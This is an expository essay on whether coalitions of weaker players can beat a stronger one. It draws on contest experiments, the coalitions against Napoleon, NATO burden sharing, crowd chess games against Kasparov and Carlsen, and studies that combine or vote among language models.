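Effort above the predicted level tends to fall with experience. In the experiment by Abbink and colleagues, teams spent more than four times the predicted amount on average, but about 2.6 times towards the end. In Fallucchi and colleagues' contests between a mixed group and an equal one, estimated spending per group fell from about 131 points in the first round to 55 in the forty-fifth, still more than twice the 24 points predicted for selfish players. The fall would harm a coalition only if its members cut back faster than the lone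 player.

People may sustain their effort better when they do physical work than when they spend points. Erev and colleagues (1993) paid people to pick oranges in a grove. Output was 35% higher when teams competed for a bonus, and it tended to rise over time. It fell over time when people were paid individually or shared their team's earnings without competing.

### Communication and punishment

Abbink and colleagues also let members of four-person teams punish one another after seeing what each had spent. A member could pay one point to take three from a teammate. Participants did so, although purely selfish players never would. By the final rounds, these teams spent more than twice as much as teams that could not punish, and their members contributed much more similar amounts.

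Both teams in these contests could punish, so neither gained an advantage from the extra spending. Contest spending alone used up more than three-quarters of the prize, and the cost of punishment brought total losses above the prize's value. Sheremeta reports that in an experiment by Sääksvuori and colleagues (2011), groups that could punish did better than groups that could not. A coalition facing one person might benefit in the same way, because a lone player has no free-riders to punish. If punishment doubled the spending of a team of four and the lone player did not respond, the team's chance of winning would rise from about 67% to 80%.

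Communication within a group can also strengthen it. Sheremeta's review describes experiments in which most groups cooperated at very high levels under the weakest-link rule once their members could talk, as theory would suggest. As with punishment, groups that communicate may compete so hard that they end up with less money, but most still choose to talk when they can. Communication between opposing groups can instead reduce or end the conflict.

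A leader may be enough to coordinate a group. Eisenkopf (2014) found that members adjusted their effort to their leader's recommendation, especially when the leader received a fixed payment. This suggests that people are more willing to follow someone who does not profit from their work.

Talking can also reduce effort. In an experiment by Sheremeta and Zhang (2010), teams that discussed the contest and made one joint decision spent less than individuals did. Ke reports that Sheremeta and Zhang attributed this to groups being more cautious about risk. Since individuals tend to overspend, such discussion can leave people with more money even if it makes them less likely to win. A coalition that needs to win almost regardless of what it spends might prefer members who decide separately and feel strong pressure to contribute.

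### A much abler opponent

The stakes in these experiments were small. In Herbst and colleagues' experiment, the prize was worth €10 in the few rounds that counted towards payment. Spending roughly doubled when Ke, Konrad and Morath offered a prize of 900 points instead of 450, so people do respond to the amount at stake. But a student who risks a few euros out of loyalty may behave differently when a job or a life is at risk.

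The lone player in the contests against two or four people also had no more ability and no larger a budget than each opponent. Four people with 1,000 points each can easily outspend one person with 1,000. A dominant firm or state would usually have greater ability, a larger budget or both. Even in the voting experiment, the strongest player had only 2.25 times as many votes as each weak player, far short of the tenfold advantage in the earlier calculations.

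The experiments can still roughly indicate how many people it would take to match a more able opponent. In Abbink and colleagues' study, each team member spent about half as much as the lone player. If that ratio stayed the same, a team would need twice as many members as the ability ratio, so four people could match an opponent twice as able, and 20 could match one ten times as able. Under the standard theory with constant costs, no number would be enough in either case.

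The ratio might not stay the same. People in larger groups gave less effort in the experiments by Rapoport and Bornstein and by Levine and Palfrey, so each of 20 members might give much less than half as much as their opponent. Coalition members might also become discouraged against a player who usually wins, and the strong side may try harder. In an experiment by Bhattacharya (2015), cited in Sheremeta's review, one group had lower costs or a better chance of winning for the same effort, and its members tended to work harder than their opponents.

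Being a single decision-maker can also be an advantage. Sheremeta's review cites work by Kugler and Bornstein (2013) on contests in which one person plays the role of a whole group. That person usually has a better chance of winning than the opposing group, whose members decide separately. Four people may therefore have succeeded against one largely because they had more in total to spend and to gain.

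## Coalitions of states against a dominant power

States that combine against a stronger one often have more soldiers and money between them than it does, much as the groups in the laboratory had more points to spend. But states have much more to lose than the students in those experiments, and any member can leave the coalition by making a separate peace. Political scientists call arming or allying against a stronger state "balancing", and siding with it "bandwagoning". According to balance-of-power theory, balancing is the normal response, so no state should dominate its neighbours for long.

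### How often states combine against the strongest

Balance-of-power theory predicts poorly outside modern Europe. *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (William Wohlforth and colleagues, 2007) examined eight cases covering more than 2,000 years, including Assyria, Rome and ancient China, and found no general tendency towards balance. Some potential allies left the fighting to others, and some could not tell which neighbour was the main threat. Dominance lasted where the conqueror governed new territory well enough to draw taxes and soldiers from it.

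*The balance of power in world history*, a companion book edited by Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, surveys more than forty state systems over 7,500 years (Oxford University Press, 2019). According to this blog summary, balanced and unbalanced outcomes were about equally common, and most systems moved towards domination by a single power, sometimes for centuries.

A coalition can form and still fail to stop a stronger state. In China in the third century BC, six large states allied several times against a seventh, Qin, which was growing stronger than any of them. But Qin bribed or attacked the members one by one, and by 221 BC it had conquered all six.

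Europe had a different history. In a 2005 study, Jack Levy and William Thompson examined great powers there between 1495 and 1999. *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* (Levy and Thompson 2007) summarizes their earlier finding that great powers systematically balanced against land powers that came close to dominating the continent, but not against weaker leading land powers.

States did not treat sea powers the same way. Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, found that when one state held more of the world's naval power, other states formed fewer and smaller coalitions against it, and more and larger alliances with it. They attribute this to sea powers wanting access to markets more than they want other great powers' territory. This resembles the voting experiment in which weak players deserted a strong one mainly when it had the power to keep the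 whole prize.

The two groups of researchers agree that Europe balanced against would-be conquerors, but disagree about how far that result applies elsewhere. Levy and Thompson think the theory may also apply to other self-contained continental systems, but ancient China was such a system and came under one ruler. The groups also use different measures, since Levy and Thompson count the coalitions that formed, whereas Wohlforth and colleagues examine whether any state came to dominate. Qin's neighbours would count as a success on the first measure and a failure on the second. A review of four books on the subject, summarised in Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, accepts at most a weak version of the theory, in which states face pressure to balance but a balance may not result.

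### Why the early coalitions against France broke up

France fought most of Europe between 1792 and 1815, first as a revolutionary republic and then under Napoleon. By the usual count, seven coalitions opposed it, and the first five failed.

| Coalition | How it ended |
|---|---|
| First, 1792–97 | Prussia and Spain made separate peaces in 1795, and Austria did so after further defeats |
| Second, 1798–1802 | Russia withdrew after a defeat in Switzerland, and Austria after Marengo and Hohenlinden |
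| Third, 1805 | Austria lost an army at Ulm before the Russians arrived, and both lost at Austerlitz |
| Fourth, 1806–07 | Prussia lost at Jena before the Russians arrived, and Russia lost at Friedland |
| Fifth, 1809 | Austria fought with no other great power beside it on the main front and lost at Wagram |

The allies lost several of these wars because they coordinated poorly. *From Berlin to Leipzig* (Leggiere, 2003) describes how an Austrian army marched north in 1799 instead of helping the Russians in Switzerland. The French crushed a Russian force of 30,000 at Zurich and then routed another of 28,000, and Tsar Paul left the war. In November 1805, Prussia promised to join the allies with 180,000 men if Napoleon did not withdraw within four weeks. Napoleon won at Austerlitz a month later, before the Prussians had delivered their ultimatum. Prussia went to war in 1806 and lost 165,000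 men in little over a month.

France could therefore fight its enemies one after another. The Tullock function can be used to estimate this advantage roughly. Suppose that three allies each have half the dominant power's strength and that r = 3. If they fight together, they win 77% of the time. If the dominant power fights them separately and recovers fully between wars, each ally has an 11% chance of winning, and the chance that at least one wins is 30%. At r = 1, the allies would do better separately, with a 70% chance that at least one wins, compared with 60% for a joint attempt. Fighting separately hurts the allies only when the stronger side wins fairly reliably, as Napoleon did for most of his career.

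The allies also had different aims and bore different burdens. Austria, Prussia and Russia quarrelled over Poland, which all three had helped to divide. The continental states supplied most of the soldiers and suffered the invasions, while Britain was safe behind its navy and could pay others to fight.

Historians and political scientists dispute whether these states were trying to balance against France. The historian Paul Schroeder, and after him Richard Rosecrance and Chih-Cheng Lo, point out that many of them hid, bargained or sided with France for years. Whiteneck (2001), in *Long-term bandwagoning and short-term balancing*, replies that most of them left the coalitions only after France had beaten or occupied them. He does not count Spain as bandwagoning freely, because it had to choose between joining France and being destroyed.

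Whiteneck describes the decision as a small game in which France can reward or threaten a continental state, and the state can join a coalition or stay out. France does better with threats whatever the state does. If France threatens it, the state does best by staying out when Britain is inactive and by joining when Britain supplies money, ships and troops.

The game fits 1813 well, but Whiteneck chose its payoffs by judgement, so it illustrates his reading of the period rather than testing it. British subsidies had also helped bring Austria into the war of 1805, but they did not protect it from the defeat that made it leave.

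### What changed in 1813

Napoleon first became much weaker. According to Michael Leggiere's *Napoleon and the Struggle for Germany* (2015), only 93,000 of the 600,000 men who invaded Russia in 1812 returned, and the French also lost 180,000 horses. More than half of the men who returned were Austrians and Prussians, whose governments would both change sides within the year. Napoleon could conscript new infantry within months, but he could not replace his cavalry as quickly.

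Russia and Prussia formed the Sixth Coalition in February 1813. They promised 230,000 men between them and agreed not to make peace separately. In May, about 88,000 of their troops met 145,000 of Napoleon's at Lützen and lost. Nearly three weeks later, at Bautzen, about 96,000 faced 144,000 and lost again.

The defeats at Lützen and Bautzen both came close to ending the war. Leggiere judges that Napoleon was within hours of encircling the allied army at Lützen, and that he might have captured the Tsar and the Prussian king at Bautzen if Marshal Ney had followed orders. After Bautzen, the Russian commander wanted to retreat into Poland for six weeks to rest his army, leaving the Prussians to follow or fight alone. The Tsar overruled him, and that decision, along with Ney's mistake, helped the coalition survive.

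An armistice from June to August gave the allies time to fix the faults of the earlier coalitions. Britain agreed to pay Russia and Prussia £7 million in subsidies, and they promised in return not to make a separate peace. Britain offered Sweden another £1 million for 30,000 troops. Austria joined in August, so Napoleon faced all the other great powers at once for the first time.

The allies then combined troops from different countries in each army. The main army, under the Austrian general Schwarzenberg, had 220,000 Austrians, Prussians and Russians. The Prussian general Blücher led 105,000 Russians and Prussians in Silesia, and Bernadotte, a former French marshal who had become crown prince of Sweden, led 140,000 men of several nations in north Germany. (Leggiere's 2003 article puts the last two armies at 75,000 and 120,000.) This made it hard for a government to withdraw its own soldiers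 to spare them, and Napoleon could no longer defeat one country's forces without also fighting the others.

Their plan was named after Trachenberg, the Silesian castle where the allied rulers agreed on it in July. According to a paper in *Le Operazioni Interforze e Multinazionali nella Storia Militare*, officers from different countries had drafted separate plans in light of the earlier failures and reached similar conclusions. The three armies would form a wide arc around the French. Whichever one Napoleon approached would retreat, while the other two attacked his flanks, his supply lines and the generals he had left behind. Leggiere's chapter *Trachenberg and Reichenbach* explains that the allies accepted such an unusual plan because they had lost twice in the spring despite cooperating better than ever.

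Napoleon marched against Blücher in August, and Blücher fell back. Schwarzenberg then advanced on Dresden, so Napoleon turned back and left Marshal Macdonald with about 100,000 men to watch Blücher. Blücher promptly attacked them. The table gives the losses Leggiere reports for the year's main battles.

| Battle | French commander | French losses | Allied losses | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lützen, 2 May | Napoleon | 22,000 | About 11,400 | France |
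| Bautzen, 20–21 May | Napoleon | At least 22,500 | About 12,750 | France |
| Großbeeren, 23 August | Oudinot | More than 3,000 | More than 1,000 | Allies |
| Katzbach, 26 August, and the retreat | Macdonald | 30,000 | Under 1,000 on the first day | Allies |
| Dresden, 26–27 August | Napoleon | 10,000 | 38,000 | France |
| Kulm, 29–30 August | Vandamme | 25,000 | 11,000 | Allies |
| Dennewitz, 6 September | Ney | 21,500 | 9,700 | Allies |

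Napoleon won all three battles he commanded, even Dresden, where he had 135,000 men against 215,000. His subordinates lost all four of theirs, along with nearly 80,000 men, while the allies lost roughly 23,000. The French advantage in ability depended heavily on Napoleon, who could be in only one place, and the allies gained most where he was absent. The allies did not keep strictly to the plan, and Schwarzenberg's army suffered their worst defeat of the autumn when it stood and fought at Dresden.

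Numbers alone don't explain the result. In August, Napoleon's main forces came to about 370,000 men, not counting garrisons and a corps at Hamburg, while the three allied armies had between 415,000 and 465,000, a lead of at most 1.3 to 1. By early September, though, he had lost 150,000 men since the armistice, and another 50,000 were sick. In October the allies closed in on him at Leipzig with more than 300,000 men against fewer than 200,000, and this time they beat an army under his personal command. He abdicated the following April.

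It is hard to say how much credit the plan deserves, because the French army was starving and rain had washed out the roads. Napoleon also sent two expeditions against Berlin under marshals whom Leggiere considers unfit for independent command, while Davout, perhaps his best marshal, stayed in Hamburg. Leggiere still credits the allies for their strategy more than he blames Napoleon for failing to counter it. The same plan might well have failed against the army Napoleon had before he invaded Russia.

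The burdens remained unequal, and Prussia, the smaller ally, bore more than its share. It suffered nearly three-quarters of the allied losses at Lützen, and its king kept his troops in Saxony when only a small corps stood between the French and Berlin. In contest terms, he valued the prize more than his partners did, since he would probably have lost his throne in a defeat.

The allies also put off dividing the spoils. They all wanted the French out of central Europe, which was close to a public prize, but they disagreed about most other things. Austria hoped to keep France strong enough to restrain Russia, and the agreement the allies signed in September 1813 left the division of Napoleon's Polish duchy for later. Theorists expect the prospect of a later fight over the prize to discourage alliances, and such a fight nearly broke out when the allies took up the question at the Congress of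 Vienna. The quarrel became so bitter that in January 1815 Britain and Austria signed a secret alliance with France against Russia and Prussia.

### Coalitions in battle since 1900

The Napoleonic wars are only one case. For a broader comparison, Cappella Zielinski and Grauer (2022), in *Practice Makes Perfect for Battlefield Coalitions*, compiled data on 492 major battles in 62 wars between states from 1900 to 2003. Battlefield coalitions, which they define as forces from different political communities fighting side by side, won almost 54% of their battles, while armies fighting alone won 45%.

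Much of that difference comes from the United States. In the same data, coalitions without American forces won slightly less often than lone armies did, though the gap could be due to chance. Coalitions with American forces fielded an average of 58% of the troops in their battles, while those without them fielded about half. This evidence suggests that fighting as a coalition neither helps nor hurts much, and that bringing more or better troops does help. However, the comparison does not hold training, weapons or terrain constant, so difficulty coordinating could still hurt coalitions, with some other advantage offsetting the harm.

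Experience fighting together seems to help. Coalitions in which at least two partners had recently fought alongside each other won nearly 60% of the time, compared with 40% for the rest. Cappella Zielinski and Grauer illustrate the difficulty of coordination with Britain and France in 1914. The British government told its commander, Sir John French, to keep losses low and take no orders from an allied general, but the French commander, Joseph Joffre, believed he had authority over all the troops on the front. Joffre had to plead for cooperation before the Battle of the Marne, and the argument delayed the attack. Sir John accepted Joffre's direction during the battle but took back his independence afterwards. By October the two armies had settled on a divided command, which worked well enough at Ypres.

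Part of the 20-point gap may reflect which coalitions survive. Those that lose badly the first time often break up, as Austria and Prussia showed repeatedly, so the ones that fight again are more likely to be strong. Prior experience also made no difference for coalitions that included American forces or consisted only of democracies.

*Organizing for performance* (Cappella Zielinski and Grauer, 2020) argues that the way coalition partners organise their joint forces explains much of the variation in how well they fight. *Better Together Or Alone?* (Cappella Zielinski, Grauer and Poast, 2018) concludes that non-democracies gain from fighting alongside partners on the same battlefield, while democracies gain little.

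Selection affects all of these results because governments choose when to form coalitions. They may do so because victory looks likely, which would make coalitions look stronger than they are, or because they are too desperate to fight alone, which would make coalitions look weaker. *The Effective Power of Military Coalitions* tries to address this by modelling the decision to contribute along with the fighting. Its simulations suggest that earlier American entry into the major wars of the twentieth century could have changed their outcomes, even allowing for allies who would have done less as a result. The estimates depend on the model's assumptions about how states bargain and decide, which cannot be tested on wars that did not happen.

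### Who pays for a common defence

Battle records show how coalitions fought, but seldom how much each member held back. The best evidence on that comes from NATO, the alliance that the United States, Canada and ten European states founded in 1949. NATO has kept comparable spending figures for decades, though it is not a coalition of the weak, since it includes the strongest state in the world.

Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser used those figures in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966). They treated deterrence as a public prize because preventing an attack benefits every ally. They predicted that the largest ally, like the keenest member in the earlier examples, would spend a bigger share of its income than the others because it has the most to protect. They also predicted that the alliance as a whole would spend too little.

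In 1964, broadly as predicted, richer allies tended to spend a larger share of national income on defence, from about 9% in the United States to less than 2% in Luxembourg. Portugal was poor but spent heavily because it was fighting to keep its African colonies, and only Portugal benefited from that.

Todd Sandler and several co-authors later reported that the link between size and burden faded after the late 1960s. By then NATO had moved from relying on American nuclear weapons towards using conventional troops as well. A tank brigade in West Germany protects West Germany more than it protects Portugal, so defence became less of a public prize and each state had more reason to pay for its own. Sandler and Hirofumi Shimizu (2014) found the link again in the years after 2004.

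In 2025, the size of a NATO member's economy was a poor guide to the share of national income it spent on defence. NATO estimated that August that the United States would spend 3.2%, less than Poland (4.5%), Lithuania (4.0%), Latvia (3.7%) and Estonia (3.4%), which all border Russia or its ally Belarus. Spain, whose economy is far larger than that of any Baltic state, would spend 2.0%. Distance from Russia now seems to explain these shares better than wealth does.

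The United States still carried more than its share, with about 53% of the allies' combined income but about 62% of their defence spending. If the other members had spent the same share of income as the Americans, the alliance's total spending would have risen by about 16%. That shortfall is noticeable but far smaller than the simplest theory predicts, in which only the member that values defence most contributes. The 16% figure may overstate the free-riding, because American spending also pays for forces in Asia and elsewhere that do little for Europe's defence.

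European governments planned to spend more on defence in 2026. Poland budgeted 4.8% of national income, and Germany about €108 billion, up from roughly €86 billion in 2025. In June 2025, NATO allies had agreed to spend 3.5% of national income on core defence by 2035, and another 1.5% on related needs such as roads and cyber security. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made the threat more pressing, and the United States had made its protection seem less certain. Free-riding theory predicts that allies will spend more when they can no longer rely on the largest contributor, but fear of Russia alone would produce the same budgets.

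### Gaps in ability between states

In nearly all of these contests, the strong side's advantage in ability was small. The Duke of Wellington reckoned that Napoleon's presence on a battlefield was worth 40,000 men. At Dresden, that would have made Napoleon's 135,000 troops count as 175,000, an ability ratio of about 1.3. The military analyst Trevor Dupuy estimated that German soldiers in the Second World War were 20% to 30% more effective, man for man, than the British and Americans they fought. A dominant state is usually stronger because it is larger, and a coalition can match its size by adding members.

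States have sometimes fought much more capable opponents. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, about 50,000 soldiers of the Mahdist state attacked 25,000 British and Egyptian troops who had machine guns and modern artillery. About 10,000 attackers and fewer than 50 defenders died. The Mahdists outnumbered their opponents two to one, but this did not help them because most never got close enough to fight.

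Two years earlier, at Adwa, Emperor Menelik of Ethiopia had combined the armies of many regional rulers, perhaps 100,000 men, and destroyed an Italian force of fewer than 20,000. His army also outnumbered its enemy, but many of his soldiers carried modern rifles, which he had spent years buying from Europeans.

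## Pooling weaker players or models against a stronger one

The contests described so far depend mostly on effort, such as how many troops an ally sends or how much a member spends. In chess or medicine, success depends on making the right decision, and a hundred people can all work hard and make the same mistake. The evidence on skill comes from games in which crowds or teams of professionals faced a stronger player, and from tests in which researchers combined weaker language models (programs that answer questions and write text or code) to match a stronger one.

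### Three ways to pool judgement

The simplest way to pool members' judgments is to vote and go with the most popular option. Members can instead each make a suggestion and pick the best, or divide the problem among themselves. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) applies a similar classification, taken from the psychologist Ivan Steiner, to teams of language models. Steiner also included averaging, the equivalent of voting when the answer is a number. In Francis Galton's 1907 example, people at a fair guessed the weight of an ox, and the median guess was within 0.8% of the truth.

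Picking the best suggestion works even if most members are usually wrong, because one success is enough, as in the best-shot contests with luck described earlier. If each member independently finds the right answer 10% of the time, at least one member of a group of 22 will find it about 90% of the time. The group still has to recognise that answer, which is hard when it is a chess move whose consequences appear 20 moves later.

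Dividing the work helps most when the parts are separate, such as when each member explores a different line of play. If every part has to be right, such as when a defender must hold every front, extra members help more by checking one another's steps than by adding new steps.

### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose 101 people vote between two options, and each independently has a 60% chance of being right. On average, about 61 of them vote for the right option, and the number is seldom more than ten away from that, so the majority is right about 98% of the time. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time. With 11 voters, the figures are about 75% and 25%. The Marquis de Condorcet described this pattern, now called the jury theorem, in 1785.

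The same arithmetic gives the number of weaker voters needed to match an expert by majority vote. About 40 independent voters who are right 60% of the time match an expert who is right 90% of the time, and about 130 match one who is right 99% of the time. If the voters are right 55% of the time, matching the first expert takes about 160. If they are right 50% of the time or less, no number is enough. A crowd can therefore beat an expert on questions that its members mostly understand, and does worst on those that only an expert can answer. With more than two options, a crowd can succeed even if its members are right less than half the time, because the right option needs only more votes than any other.

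Shared errors weaken the gain. If ρ is the correlation between voters' errors, a standard formula says that n voters carry as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. *Model Capability Dominates*, a study of language models in a mathematics competition, gives the example of eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3, which *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) counts as 2.6 independent votes. At the same correlation, 101 voters are worth 3.3 votes, and so are a million. Three independent voters who are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority only 65% of the time.

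Adding voters may not make the majority more accurate when some questions mislead nearly everyone. In the extreme case, every voter answers the same 60 questions out of 100 correctly and misses the same 40. The majority is then right 60% of the time, the same as each voter, however many people vote.

### Crowds against chess champions

Chess ratings can be used to estimate the gap between a champion and a crowd. Under the Elo system, a player rated d points above the opponent can expect to score 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) points per game, where a draw counts as half a point. This is the Tullock function with r = 1, if we take a player's strength to be 10^(rating/400). A player rated 400 points higher is therefore 10 times as strong.

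In June 1999, Garry Kasparov began an internet chess game open to anyone. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries played against him, choosing each move by vote. Kasparov was rated 2851, then a record. A player rated 2500, the usual standard for a grandmaster, would expect to score 12% against him, and a club player rated 1600 less than 0.1%. The hosts worried that the game would be one-sided, because Anatoly Karpov had easily beaten a crowd of internet voters in 1996, so they hired four young players to recommend moves and opened a discussion forum.

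The crowd came to rely on one of the four, 15-year-old Irina Krush. She kept the forum's analysis in a single, up-to-date tree of variations, so members could divide the search without repeating work. Stronger players, including grandmasters in St Petersburg, began sending her their ideas. Voters followed her recommendation on every move from the tenth to the fiftieth.

Later computer analysis proved that the position after move 50 was a draw with correct play. On move 54, Krush and the forum recommended giving up a pawn, which lost the game. Another adviser, the 16-year-old grandmaster Étienne Bacrot, had suggested a queen move that would have held the draw, but the group did not choose it. Four moves later, Krush's advice arrived late because of an email mix-up, and a weaker move won the vote by 49% to 44%. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months.

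Both sides had help. Kasparov read the crowd's public forum and sometimes consulted two assistants. Many of his opponents used chess engines, programs that calculate the best move, and some linked their computers together. The engines of 1999 helped greatly in most positions, but their advice was worthless in the final endgame, when the crowd most needed help.

Magnus Carlsen played a similar game against a crowd in April and May 2025, which ended in a draw after 32 moves. His peak rating of 2882 is the highest ever, according to FlowingData's *Magnus Carlsen chess match against the wisdom of crowds* (2025). Each side had 24 hours per move, and the format shuffled the starting positions of the pieces so that neither side could rely on memorised openings. The crowd had five coaches, one of them a grandmaster, and posted more than 30,000 comments on its forum, according to TarjeiJS's *Magnus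 Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*.

More than 143,000 people signed up to play Magnus Carlsen, but they cast only 508,000 votes, or about 16,000 a move. On the fifth move, 35% voted for a blunder that would have lost a piece, and it fell 700 votes short of being played. After a later scare, members organised their discussion better and began listing in advance the moves that would lose at once. Carlsen said they gave him no chances after that. LatestLY's *Chess Grandmaster Magnus Carlsen Is Forced Into a Draw* (2025) reports that Chess.com, the host, had predicted an easy win for him.

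Chess.com's report of the match mentions no rule about engines. By 2025 a free engine on a phone could beat any human, and voters had a day for each move, which was plenty of time to consult one. If a few voters did so and argued for the engine's moves on the forum, they could have made the crowd much stronger than its members. The coaches' advice could also explain the sound play, so the draw is weak evidence of what 143,000 unaided amateurs can do.

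Skill does not add up the way money does. If it did, 16,000 voters rated 1600 would have had about ten times Carlsen's strength at his peak, and should have scored 91%. Crowds lost four earlier matches, to Karpov, Kasparov, Carlsen and Viswanathan Anand. Paul describes two of these matches in *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player*. One draw in five games against world champions suggests that a crowd plays roughly as well as the best advice it can recognise. That may still be a large gain for an average member, who would almost never draw with any of these champions.

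### Professionals against machines in 2017

Crowds include many people who know little about the game, but a team of experts can also lose to a stronger player. In May 2017, five of China's best Go players played as a team against AlphaGo, a program made by the AI company DeepMind. Google's *AlphaGo’s next move* (2017) names them as Shi Yue, Mi Yuting, Tang Weixing, Chen Yaoye and Zhou Ruiyang, all of the highest professional rank. They sat together and discussed their moves, and AlphaGo won. That week it also won all three of its games against Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, as 9to5Google's *AlphaGo retires after decisive sweep as DeepMind moves on to practical applications* reports.

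The gap in strength was probably large. The previous winter, AlphaGo had won all 60 of its online games against leading professionals. That would be unlikely unless its odds of winning each game were at least about 20 to 1, although the games were fast, which favours a machine. If the ability ratio was 20 to 1, five players would fall well short even if their strengths added up. The five had also studied many of the same games, so they were likely to overlook the same moves. A single exhibition game cannot show how much discussion helped them. Chen said afterwards that playing as a team took a lot of coordination.

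In January 2017, four poker professionals played a much longer match against Libratus, a Carnegie Mellon University program. They specialised in heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player game with no cap on bets. Each played the program separately, but between sessions they studied its play and planned strategy together. Over 20 days and 120,000 hands, they lost $1,766,250 in chips, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*.

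Brown and Sandholm report in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* that Libratus beat the four players by 14.7 big blinds (the larger of the two compulsory bets) per hundred hands, and that each player lost individually. The margin was more than twice that of Libratus's win over the best earlier poker program. Luck decides many hands, so a single hand has low decisiveness, but over 120,000 hands luck largely cancels out and the better side is almost sure to finish ahead.

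The professionals looked for weaknesses in Libratus and shared what they found. Each night, Libratus's software identified the bets that had exposed gaps in its strategy, and a supercomputer repaired the three most important gaps. Soon after one player found a weakness, none of the four could exploit it. Pooling therefore helped both sides, because four people searching for weaknesses also exposed more gaps for the program to repair.

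The prize money gave the players a reason to keep discoveries to themselves. Each was guaranteed $20,000, and they split another $120,000 according to how much better each did than the worst performer. A player who shared a useful trick raised his teammates' scores and could lower his own share. They cooperated anyway, much as people in laboratory contests contributed more than selfish players would.

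Programs have since become much stronger. Later in 2017, AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing against itself, won 89 of 100 games against the version that had defeated Ke Jie. In 2019 the makers of Libratus produced Pluribus, which beat professionals at six-player poker after training that would have cost about $150 in rented computing time. The same teams would do worse today than they did in the 2017 matches, when programs had only just overtaken the best human players.

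A stronger player can still have weaknesses, though. In 2023 the amateur Kellin Pelrine beat KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human, in 14 games out of 15. He used a strategy that researchers had found by training another program to search for KataGo's mistakes. A weaker side may gain more from finding one such flaw than from playing slightly better overall, as long as its opponent does not fix the flaw quickly.

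### Mixing the answers of language models

Researchers can repeat tests on language models thousands of times, which they cannot do with world champions. In *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) combined six models that anyone could download. Each model answered a request, then read all six answers and wrote a new one. Finally, one of the models merged the new answers.

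They tested the mixture on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which another model compares answers to 805 requests with GPT-4's answers. After a correction for length, the mixture won 65.1% of comparisons. GPT-4o, then a leading model from OpenAI, won 57.5%, and the best of the six members won 51.3%. A lighter version with one fewer round won 59.3% and cost less to run than GPT-4o. Merging the answers worked much better than having a model choose one of them.

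Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, tested whether the weaker models in a mixture were helping. Merging six answers from the strongest model, WizardLM, won 65.7% of comparisons, while a mixture of all six models with the same number of rounds won 59.1%. Adding a weaker model makes the answers more varied but worse. In more than 200 further experiments, both quality and variety improved the result, but quality mattered more.

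Wang and colleagues had reported the opposite, with 61.3% for six different models and 56.7% for six answers from a single model. The difference seems to come from which model they repeated. In their figures for individual models, Qwen1.5-110B scored 56.7%, while WizardLM scored 63.8% and beat the mixture. But a team of copies of the best member is a poor model of a coalition of weak players, because it works only if the best member can be copied.

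### Votes in the newest tests

Studies from 2026 find that a plain vote among models seldom beats the best of them. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, tested voting on 3,076 medical questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested it on legal questions, and *SLMJury* (2026) tested it on judging whether an answer is correct.

| Task | Voters | Majority vote | Best single model |
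|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 12 models, large and small | 88.0% | 88.3% |
| Medical questions | The 6 smaller models | 85.1% | 86.8% |
| Colombian law | 15 models | 84.3% | 90.5% |
| Judging answers | Best 3 of the top 5 judges | 89.61% | 89.55% |

Asking all 12 models the medical questions cost 10.2 times as much as asking the best one. Even the best committee the researchers could find with hindsight, a group of four, scored only 89.4% and cost 3.1 times as much as the best model.

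Shared errors are the main reason. When models got a question about Colombian law wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. All 12 models missed 107 of the medical questions, and on 94 of these at least eight chose the same wrong answer. Some of that agreement may reflect faults in the test. A newer model checked the answer key and judged it wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65 of the 107 questions.

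In the legal study, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions. Guessing could produce a similar figure, so this may not show that the models could together answer far more questions than their vote got right. If each question had four options, 15 random guesses would include the right answer 98.7% of the time.

Open-ended problems give better evidence of unused knowledge. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested 13 small models in teams of up to 30 copies. On school mathematics problems, one copy was right 34% of the time on average, while at least one of 30 was right 54% of the time. Voting captured almost none of that gain. Letting the copies read one another's answers and revise their own raised accuracy by about 27 percentage points, but one partner helped as much as 29. Much of the improvement probably came from a second chance to think, since the models had to give their first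 answer before explaining it.

Averaging did little better. When the models estimated quantities such as those in physics or geography, errors shared by all copies of a model made up about 87% of the squared error, and averaging cannot remove shared errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that mixing five different models cut the average error by 6.6% compared with teams of identical copies, but the mixture was no better than a team of copies of its best member.

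### When a test can pick the winner

Weaker models do best when there is a reliable way to separate good suggestions from bad ones. In *Diversity over Scale*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) entered five small models from different companies in 22 machine-learning competitions. Each model had 8 to 12 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour. In each of 200 rounds, every model tried to improve the same program. The researchers' software then ran all five versions, kept the best one, and showed every model which attempts had crashed.

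| Model or team | Share of the first program's error removed | Cost per competition |
|---|---|---|
| Five small models together | 38.1% | $1.42 |
| Best small model alone (Qwen 3.5 9B) | 27.6% | $0.41 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 12.4% | $0.58 |
| Qwen 3.5, 122 billion parameters | 41.4% | $1.90 |

In the typical competition, the team's final error was 16.7% lower than the 70-billion model's and 7.1% higher than the 122-billion model's. The team spent a median of $0.10 to reach the 70-billion model's final score. All five members contributed, and 59% of the improvements built on another member's program.

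The team also wrote 1,000 programs per competition, while each single model wrote 200. The researchers did not give the best small model 1,000 attempts, so some of the team's advantage may come from trying more often. The team's lead over that model was not statistically significant in a competition-by-competition comparison.

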